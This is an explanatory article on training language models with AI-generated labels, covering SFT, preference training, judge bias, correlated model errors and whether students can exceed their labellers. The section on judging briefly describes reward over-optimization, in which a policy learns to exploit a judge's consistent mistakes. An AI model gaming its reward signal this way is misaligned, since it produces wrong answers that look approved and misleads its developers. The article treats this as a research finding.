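# AI-labelled training data and the limits set by the labelling model

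## What AI-labelled data is and what it means to exceed the labeller

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't settle how it will respond to a request. In post-training, developers use examples of good answers and judgements of answer quality to teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and reason through problems. People once supplied nearly all of these examples and judgements, but other language models now supply a large part of them.

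AI-labelled data is training data in which an AI model supplied the answers or judgements. It is a kind of synthetic data, which Lambert defines in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. The labeller is the model or person that supplies the answers or judgements, and the student is the model that learns from them. A labeller is called a teacher when it writes answers for the student to imitate, and a critic or judge when it scores, ranks or comments on answers written by others. One model often does both jobs, and it may be stronger or weaker than its student. Ground truth is the correct answer, or what people really prefer, which may differ from what the label records.

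Much of the argument over AI-labelled data concerns the labeller ceiling, the claim that a student model cannot exceed the model that labelled its training data. How plausible this is depends a good deal on the kind of label the student gets.

### Answers, preferences and critiques

The answer to the prompt "How many days are there from 20 January to 5 March 2028?" is 45. Anyone who forgets that 2028 is a leap year gets 44.

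A teacher given this prompt writes out a solution: 11 days to the end of January, 29 in February and 5 in March make 45. The developer stores the prompt with the answer, collects many thousands more such examples, and adjusts the student so that the stored answers become more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the stored answer and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer, training minimises

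$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

When the teacher is the stronger model, practitioners call the procedure distillation. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an identity that shows where such training leads. If the answers come from a teacher whose distribution over answers is $q$, the loss splits into two parts:

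$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. In its most literal form, the labeller ceiling means that a student that minimised this loss perfectly would write "44" exactly as often as its teacher does. Real training differs in at least two ways. The student trains on a finite sample, and what it learns from that sample depends on its own pre-training. Developers also usually filter the teacher's answers first, so the data are better than the teacher's average answer.

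In preference labelling, the labeller judges answers instead of writing them. Some model, often the student itself, produces two answers to the date question, and a critic picks the better one. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. A critic's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so developers often ask more than once. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had a 32-billion-parameter judge compare each pair 32 times in random order and kept the majority verdict. On average, 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority on pairs of helpful replies, and 88.1% on pairs of summaries. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that always forgot leap years would prefer the wrong answer "44" on all 32 votes.

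Developers can use preference pairs to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, ties the difference between two scores to the chance that one answer wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. During reinforcement learning, the student, now usually called the policy, writes new answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. When the preferences or scores come from a model instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compared answers using written principles. Some developers skip the fitted reward model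 and use a judge's scores directly, for instance by having the judge check each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w) - \beta\,g(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

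The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this step, and $\beta$ controls how far the student may move away from it. $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of this step, and the loss falls when $g$ rises more for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The formula requires only that the chosen answer be marked as better, not that it be good. So, unlike the SFT loss, this loss is not minimised by copying the labeller.

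The remaining kind of label is a written critique, such as "This response gives February 28 days, but 2028 is a leap year." A critique can locate the mistake, whereas a preference carries at most one bit of information about a pair. In Constitutional AI, the model revises its answer in response to a critique, and developers fine-tune on the revision. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to improve the scoring instead. Its method, Critic-RM, samples several critiques of each answer, each with a mark from 1 to 10. It keeps only the pairs of answers whose average marks agree with a human preference label, and it trains a reward model to read the critique along with the answer before scoring. Critiques can also be used directly in reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, when Cursor trained its coding model Composer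 2.5, a judge inserted a hint where the model had made a known kind of mistake, and the model then learned to continue as it had with the hint, but without seeing it.

### How much post-training data is synthetic

Exact shares are not public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources it must cover. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for its Apertus 1.5 models, the section on synthetic data contains only a ticked "yes". This is still one of the better summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 summaries by a group at Trinity College Dublin, gave it B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness, and found that vague or incomplete information was a common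 problem.

Lambert judges that for SFT "synthetic generation has largely won", because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale. He finds the picture more mixed for preference data, since academic studies get comparable results from AI preferences but the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls synthetic data "particularly well-established" in post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the shift towards it is making post-training less labour-intensive. By July 2026, distillation was widely used in the post-training of that year's frontier models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

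Open models give some idea of how large these datasets are. Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic set from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set for the open model Olmo 3 reached 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The summary of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on FriendliAI's site describes fine-tuning on synthetic code, mathematics, science, tool use, instruction following and general knowledge, which together cover most of what an assistant does.

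Price explains much of the use of AI-labelled data. Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI label at under a cent. Because of this gap, the AI-labelled share of training data depends on whether one counts examples or money. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, stress how heavily post-training still relies on human annotation, but synthetic examples could still be far more numerous. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one in their helpfulness data. At that ratio, a developer who spent 90% of its data budget on human examples would still get about 14 synthetic examples for each human one.

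### What counts as exceeding the labeller

People who disagree about the labeller ceiling are sometimes making different comparisons. The simplest compares task performance, measured here by how many date questions the student and its labeller each answer correctly. Another compares judgement, measured by how often each identifies the better of two answers. The most demanding ignores the labeller's own ability and compares the student with the same student trained on ground truth. The invented scores below show how much the results of these comparisons can differ.

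| | Questions answered correctly | Better answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 60% | 80% |
| Student trained on the labeller's labels | 70% | 76% |
| Same student trained on ground truth | 85% | 90% |

This student beats its labeller at the task by ten points, but it is still a worse judge than the labeller, and it scores fifteen points lower than it could have if trained on correct labels. It is therefore accurate to say both that the student surpassed its labeller and that the labeller's errors held it back.

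When a stronger student does better than the weaker labeller whose labels it learned from, researchers speak of weak-to-strong generalization. They often summarise its extent as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the labeller and the ground-truth student that the weak labels close:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{labeller}}{\text{student on ground truth} - \text{labeller}} = \frac{70-60}{85-60} = 0.4.$$

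The PGR is 0 if a student trained on weak labels performs only as well as its labeller, and 1 if it performs as well as it would have with correct labels.

Beating the labeller at the task is weaker evidence if the student was already ahead before training, because it could have got worse and still be ahead. Its starting score therefore matters too. Task scores are also harder to interpret when the labeller is a critic, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A model that usually forgets the leap year when it counts alone may still choose "45" when it sees both answers side by side. A student trained on that model's preferences could then learn to count better than the model using only what the labels contained. For critics, comparing judgement is therefore more informative than comparing task scores.

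Training on ground truth is a clear standard only where answers can be checked, as in arithmetic. When two members of Banerjee's team independently compared the same 50 pairs of responses for each task, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and only 60% of the summary pairs. For tasks like these, the "ground-truth" student is in practice trained on human labels, including any errors in them.

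### The concern, and the remedy usually proposed

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger student. The paper uses this finding to dispute what it describes as common wisdom in machine learning, that "strong data builds strong models". On that view, improving a model takes data better than what it can already produce, so the strength of the available supervision may set an upper bound on capability. The bound would matter most where good labels are very expensive, as with a doctoral-level synthesis of the scientific literature, or where no human expert could write them.

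Interconnected's newsletter essay *why do some chinese ai labs distill* claims outright that a distilled student "can never be more capable than the teacher model", and suggests on that basis that tolerating some distillation could keep a competitor behind. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) makes a related claim about flexibility, that an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. This could hold even if the student beat its teacher on every benchmark. The company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, went further in an interview reported by Digital Today, calling distillation a dead end that lags the frontier on general-purpose work. Microsoft has a commercial reason to say so, since it advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as free of distillation from other companies' models. It does not object to every use of a model's own outputs, as Microsoft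 AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), lists self-distillation among the ingredients of the model's reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues point out a narrower problem with earlier methods, which trained reward models on critiques from a stronger teacher. These methods cannot improve a frontier model when no stronger teacher exists. That stops progress only if a student needs a labeller better than itself. Critic-RM is an attempt to do without one, although it still relies on human preference labels to filter its critiques.

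Lambert takes a more moderate view. He thinks that synthetic data dominates wherever models are more reliable than people, but that people remain essential at the frontier of capability, for establishing ground truth and for guiding training. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. Noise here means random errors with no learnable pattern, such as an annotator's occasional slip. Bias means systematic errors that a student could learn, such as a judge model's repeated errors on leap years. A student can run into its labeller's limits in a single round of training. This is a separate problem from model collapse, the narrowing that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. Lambert regards collapse as largely avoidable.

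The usual remedy is to have people write or rank some of the examples, either throughout the training set or only where the AI labeller is least reliable. Advocates expect these human labels to supply knowledge the labelling model lacks and to correct mistakes it makes consistently.

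## Which of the labeller's errors a student copies

### The argument for the ceiling

The labeller ceiling follows from the SFT loss under idealised conditions. The loss is lowest when the student's distribution over answers matches the labeller's, so a student with unlimited labels and enough capacity copies the labeller exactly, including its mistakes.

Adding more labellers does not help under these conditions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who supply labels in equal shares, where $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of expert $i$. The best-fitting student is their average,

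$$\hat f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

The student's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can at most equal the best expert's score.

The argument is valid, so if a student outperforms its labeller, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The argument assumes that the student answers by sampling from the distribution it learned, can represent all of the labeller's behaviour, and sees enough labels to determine that behaviour. It also assumes that the labels are answers to imitate rather than judgements of the student's own answers. Any of these assumptions can be false in practice.

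### Random errors and recognisable errors

Suppose a labeller gets 70% of date questions right and makes its mistakes at random across the questions. With enough labels, the student learns to give each right answer a probability of 0.7. If it samples from that distribution, it is right 70% of the time, which matches the ceiling argument. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, it is right every time, because it is in effect taking a majority vote over the labels. This works even if no question appears twice, since a student that has learned how date questions work can pool the evidence from all of them.

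A student can learn the right answers from a labeller that is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a labeller that picks at random from all the possible answers with probability $\rho$, and otherwise gives the right one. With ten possible answers and $\rho=0.9$, the right answer gets 19% of the labels and each wrong answer gets 9%. A student that always gives the most common answer is therefore always right, even though 81% of the labels are wrong.

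Now suppose the labeller is again right on 70% of questions, but the 30% it gets wrong are exactly those that span a leap day. The student can tell these questions from the others, so it learns to leave out 29 February. It scores 70% whether it samples or takes the most probable answer, and further labels only make it more certain of the mistake.

Taking the most probable answer can even lower accuracy. If the labeller left out the leap day on 60% of the questions that involve one and got everything else right, its accuracy would be 82%. A student that always gave the labeller's most probable answer would get every leap-day question wrong and score 70%.

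The same logic applies to labellers with different strengths. If one knows calendars and guesses at time zones, while another knows time zones and guesses at calendars, their guesses vary, so the right answer is the most common one in both subjects. The student then outperforms both labellers. If each labeller instead always gave the same wrong answer outside its own subject, the right and wrong answers would be equally common.

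An AI labeller run without randomness gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked the same question. Its mistakes are still effectively random for the student if the student can't learn any pattern that links the questions the labeller gets wrong.

### A chess model stronger than its players

Chess is a convenient test of the majority-vote effect because ratings measure playing strength directly. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves and result, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale, a rating system similar to Elo. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish,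 set to three strengths.

The outcome depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its more probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned, and near 0 it almost always plays its most probable move. At 0.001, the models capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

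Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000, using Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that estimate by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

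The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they report that moves were less varied in the data with the higher rating cap. They measured this only in positions that occurred often, mainly in openings and endgames, and they did not vary diversity on its own, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also say that their models removed errors from human play, and that this is not evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

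### What the student cannot fit

When labels are numbers, such as marks for essays, we can use theory to work out how much of the labeller's error a student copies. Let $f$ be the true mark for each essay, $g$ the labeller's mark and $s$ the mark the student gives after training. The mean squared difference between the labeller's marks and the true marks is $\|g-f\|^2$. Training picks $s$ from a class of functions by finding the one closest to $g$. Suppose this class contains $f$ and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. The class is convex, for example, when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.

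Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under these conditions

$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2.$$

The last term is the misfit, the distance that remains between the student and its labels after training. The student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the misfit. The proof starts by expanding the labeller's error:

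$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average product of the two differences. Since the class is convex, the student could move a little from $s$ towards $f$ and stay inside it. But $s$ is already the closest point to $g$, so that move cannot bring it closer to the labels. It follows that the last term is zero or positive, and dropping it gives the inequality. If the class is a linear space, the term is exactly zero and the inequality becomes an equality.

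Suppose the labeller makes two unrelated errors. It marks long essays too high, which adds 4 to its mean squared error, and its marks drift as it works through the pile, which adds 1, for a total of 5. A linear student that is given each essay's length but not its place in the pile learns to mark long essays too high but cannot learn the drift. Its misfit to the labeller's marks is 1, and its error against the correct marks is 4. If the student is given the place in the pile instead of the length, its misfit is 4 and its error is 1.

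It may seem odd that a student gains by failing to fit its training labels. The gain depends on the truth being within the student's reach, because then anything it cannot fit must be a labelling error. A student that is simply too limited for the task also fits the labels badly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula that covers both cases for linear students. If $A$ is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels, then

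$$\text{student error} = A + \text{the part of the labeller's error that the student can represent}.$$

The student beats its labeller only when the part of the error it doesn't copy is larger than $A$. Li and Cai work through an example with $A=2$ and the same error sizes of 4 and 1. The table compares this example with the case where the student can match the truth.

| Part of the labeller's error that the student copies | Labeller's error | Student's error if $A=0$ | Student's error if $A=2$ |
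|---|---|---|---|
| The part of size 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| The part of size 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Language models are not trained with squared error, and the functions that a whole network can represent do not form a convex class. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT. It also replaces the convex class with blends of $k$ models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. This brings the theory closer to practice, but it is still far from predicting how much a particular language model will gain.

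### When the more accurate labeller is the worse choice

The formula implies that choosing a less accurate labeller can produce a more accurate student. The student that sees an essay's length but not its place in the pile copies a labeller's length bias but not its drift. If this student can represent the true marks, a labeller with an error of 3, all of it from favouring long essays, leaves it with an error of 3. Its error is only 1 when the labeller has an error of 5, made up of 1 from length and 4 from drift.

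Li and Cai show that even if a developer knew the size of every labeller's error and how those errors correlate, the student's error could still lie anywhere between $A$ and $A$ plus the labeller's whole error, provided the space of possible errors has enough dimensions. Developers who combine several labellers by giving more weight to the accurate ones can therefore choose the weights badly.

Unlabelled data also cannot show whether training helped. Li and Cai construct two possible truths consistent with the same labels and the same trained student. The student's error is higher than the labeller's under one (4.25 against 3.25) and lower under the other (8.25 against 11.25). Telling the two apart requires some trusted labels. The proofs apply to squared error and to linear students that all learn in the same way, and the paper tests them only on synthetic data. The proofs establish that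 accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does so in language-model training.

Experiments with language models have found similar results. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The setup is a small-scale version of OpenAI's experiments in which GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels. The students gained more on tasks where their answers had differed more from the labeller's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and labeller. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects the accuracy gap, but similarity still predicted smaller gains after that adjustment. The study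 does not establish that similarity causes the smaller gains, because the researchers could not make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and their labellers 79.2%. Training on the labellers' answers raised the students to 82.5%, while training on ground truth gave 86.3%. Goel and colleagues examined the test questions that the labeller got wrong and the student trained on ground truth got right. The student trained on the labeller's answers got 71.9% of these right, so it avoided most of these mistakes. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the labeller got right and the ground-truth student got wrong. The student had evidently gained some of the labeller's knowledge, including knowledge that training on correct labels had not brought out.

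### Students no stronger than their labeller

In many of these explanations, the student has an advantage over its labeller, such as a richer representation of the problem. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its labeller without one. Their labeller is a linear regression with $p$ coefficients, fitted to noisy data. Their student is a linear regression of the same size, trained by the same rule on the labeller's outputs for $m$ new inputs.

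If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every coefficient and the student is identical to the teacher, so the labeller ceiling provably holds. If $m$ is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest total size. The student then loses part of what the teacher learned, and tends to lose most in the directions where the inputs vary least. If the teacher's noise is concentrated in those directions, the student loses more noise than signal and becomes better than its teacher. With too few labels, it can lose too much of the signal.

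When the student wins depends on how the inputs vary. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume the variance along the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, and study very large $p$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the student wins whenever $m/p$ is a fixed fraction below one. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, it wins only if $m/p$ is also above a critical value. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion, so this method gives no gain.

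In the random-error example, more labels helped because the labeller erred at random on each one, and these errors averaged out. Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher, however, is a fixed function whose errors come from noise in its own training data. Each new label gives the student more information about that function, including its errors.

An AI labeller is also a fixed function if it runs without randomness. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually shrank the student's advantage over its teacher towards zero. The linear model may explain that result, but its thresholds cannot be applied to a language model.

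### Why judging can be easier than producing

The labels discussed so far are answers for the student to imitate. When the labeller is a judge instead, the student produces the answers, and the judge only has to favour the correct ones.

Suppose 20% of a policy's sampled answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If the developer keeps only the accepted answers and the policy learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, its accuracy rises to 43%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by

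$$\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3.$$

The odds that an answer is correct rise from 1:4 before training to 3:4 after one round, an accuracy of 43%. If the judge's errors are independent each time, a second round raises the odds to 9:4, or 69%. If the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, accuracy stays at 43% after the second round.

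A real judge probably falls between these extremes. Suppose it always accepts a particular tenth of the wrong answers and accepts the rest 22% of the time, independently in each round. It still accepts about 30% of wrong answers overall in the first round, and its verdicts on right answers are independent as before.

| Rounds of filtering | Independent errors | A tenth of wrong answers always accepted | Same verdict every time |
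|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 58% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 62% | 43% |
| 5 | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99% | 47% | 43% |

In the middle column, accuracy rises and then falls. The judge rejects a tenth of the right answers in every round but always accepts certain wrong ones, so those wrong answers make up a growing share of what remains. This is a simple form of reward over-optimization, in which a policy exploits its judge's mistakes.

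This calculation depends only on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, not on how often it could produce a right answer itself. Checking a finished answer is often easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two primes to check a factorisation takes far less work than finding them.

Checking an answer loses its advantage over producing one when both rely on the same mistake. Suppose a judge checks the number of days from 20 January to 5 March 2028 by counting forward, but counts 28 days in February instead of 29. It rejects the correct answer, 45 days, because its count ends on 6 March, and it accepts 44 days because that count ends on 5 March. Asking it again does not help if it repeats the same mistake.

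In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in which judging has no advantage, by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Such a judge accepts every wrong answer it shares with the model it is marking and rejects every right answer to a question it gets wrong. As a result, the judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A student rewarded by such a judge would do best by matching its answers, so the labeller ceiling would apply again.

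Goel and colleagues gave nine judges the more realistic task of marking other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's true accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, against 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. The researchers suggest that a judge may have a larger advantage over the model being trained when the two are more different, but they did not test this in training.

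### How far models share their errors

It therefore matters how often a labeller and its student make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

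Models from the same company shared more errors, but using a different company's model does not eliminate the overlap. More accurate models shared more errors even after the researchers controlled for common developers and similar designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, labellers will become more accurate but provide fewer corrections that strong students could not have made themselves.

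A panel of judges is a common attempt to cancel out individual mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth roughly

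$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. In the main test the correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimates that it would have reached about 94% if the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so it isn't safe to treat unanimous labels as ground truth. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, which is closer to preference labelling, the panel was again worth about two votes.

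The pattern also appears in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

People also share errors, though apparently less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Those human figures come from other sets of questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models. That comparison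 probably favours people, because it used ten human labels per item but only nine from models, and measured human errors against a human majority.

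## GPT-4 as both teacher and critic

In 2023, developers of open models often trained them first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The preference step raised scores considerably. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the gain came from learning from AI judgements, as it seemed to, or simply from the models' first exposure to GPT-4. To test this, they had GPT-4 write the answers as well as provide the preferences.

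### The experiment

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept about 46,000 single-turn exchanges in which GPT-3.5 had answered, and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. Some students went through SFT on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. Others went through a pipeline with a preference stage:

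1. Fine-tune the base model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each remaining prompt, pair an answer from this student with one from the teacher, and ask a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) which is better.
3. Train the student on these pairs with DPO.

A tenth of the prompts was enough for the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because more SFT data barely improved Llama 7B. For preference training, developers more often take both answers in a pair from the student. Sharma and colleagues included the teacher's answer because this produced better students, so their test favoured preference training.

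They scored the students with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The score is the share of comparisons the student wins. The judge was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt. This also favoured preference training, since those students had been trained on the preferences of the model that scored them.

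### Answers worked as well as preferences

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding a critic's preferences could raise win rates by more than 10 points. The one exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's preferences, which gained much less. But SFT on the critic's answers, with no preference stage, matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the preference stage added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. The same was true for Llama 7B when Claude filled both roles.

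Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains reported for AI feedback came almost entirely from using a weaker model as the teacher than as the critic. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the student keeps writing new answers during training. With Mistral 7B, PPO added at most 3.4 points to the fine-tuned student, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and SFT on GPT-4's answers did far better than PPO. They had little computing power for this test and think that may explain PPO's small gain, so the result doesn't show what a larger PPO run could achieve.

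Llama 7B may have gained little because its own answers made uninformative pairs, or because it was poor at learning from preferences. The researchers trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's pairs to separate these two causes. The table gives the resulting win rates, in per cent.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
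| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the student model shifted the result by 23.5 points with either set of pairs, while changing the pairs shifted it by 2.6 points with either model, which is about the size of the sampling error. How much a student gains from preferences therefore seems to depend heavily on its pre-training. The test is weaker evidence about the value of better pairs, because under the study's usual design one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5, and the swap left that answer unchanged.

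### A perfect critic and a weak student

Sharma and colleagues illustrate another possible limit with a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which a student picks one action and receives a reward. There are 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy learns by imitating 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, with the true reward deciding which action in each pair is better. The researchers fit a reward model $r$ to these preferences and calculate the policy that results:

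$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability that the original student picks action $a$, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the policy can move from that student.

The imitator earns a higher average reward than the policy trained on preferences. Every preference label was correct, but the preference-trained policy remains well below the teacher because almost none of the actions the student had sampled were as good as the teacher's. It does improve on the original student.

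The formula shows how strong this limit is. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Suppose an action has that advantage over the student's usual choice. If the student picks it once in 1,000 tries, training makes it by far the most common choice. If the student picks it once in 10 million tries, its odds rise only to about 1 to 450. An action that rare will probably also be missing from the 500,000 pairs, so the reward model has no direct evidence that it is good. A smaller $\beta$ would raise its odds further, but would also let the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

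The result could reverse if the student sometimes sampled actions above the 80th percentile. Preference training could then favor those actions, while a student trained by imitation would still copy the teacher's good and bad choices about as often as the teacher makes them.

In the language-model experiment, each pair included a teacher's answer. When GPT-4 was the teacher, its answer was probably better in most pairs, so the preferences mostly pushed the student towards GPT-4, as SFT had already done. A student can also learn from the difference between two weak answers, so this is not an absolute barrier. The bandit experiment suggests that a student is also limited by the answers it samples, and the swapped pairs suggest that it is limited by its capacity to learn from them. The experiments do not show which limit mattered more.

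Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, and may not put much effort into writing thousands of them. They can therefore choose better answers than they would have written. The researchers suggest that language models are often better at writing answers than at comparing them. Comparing can also take more computation, because the judge has to read both answers.

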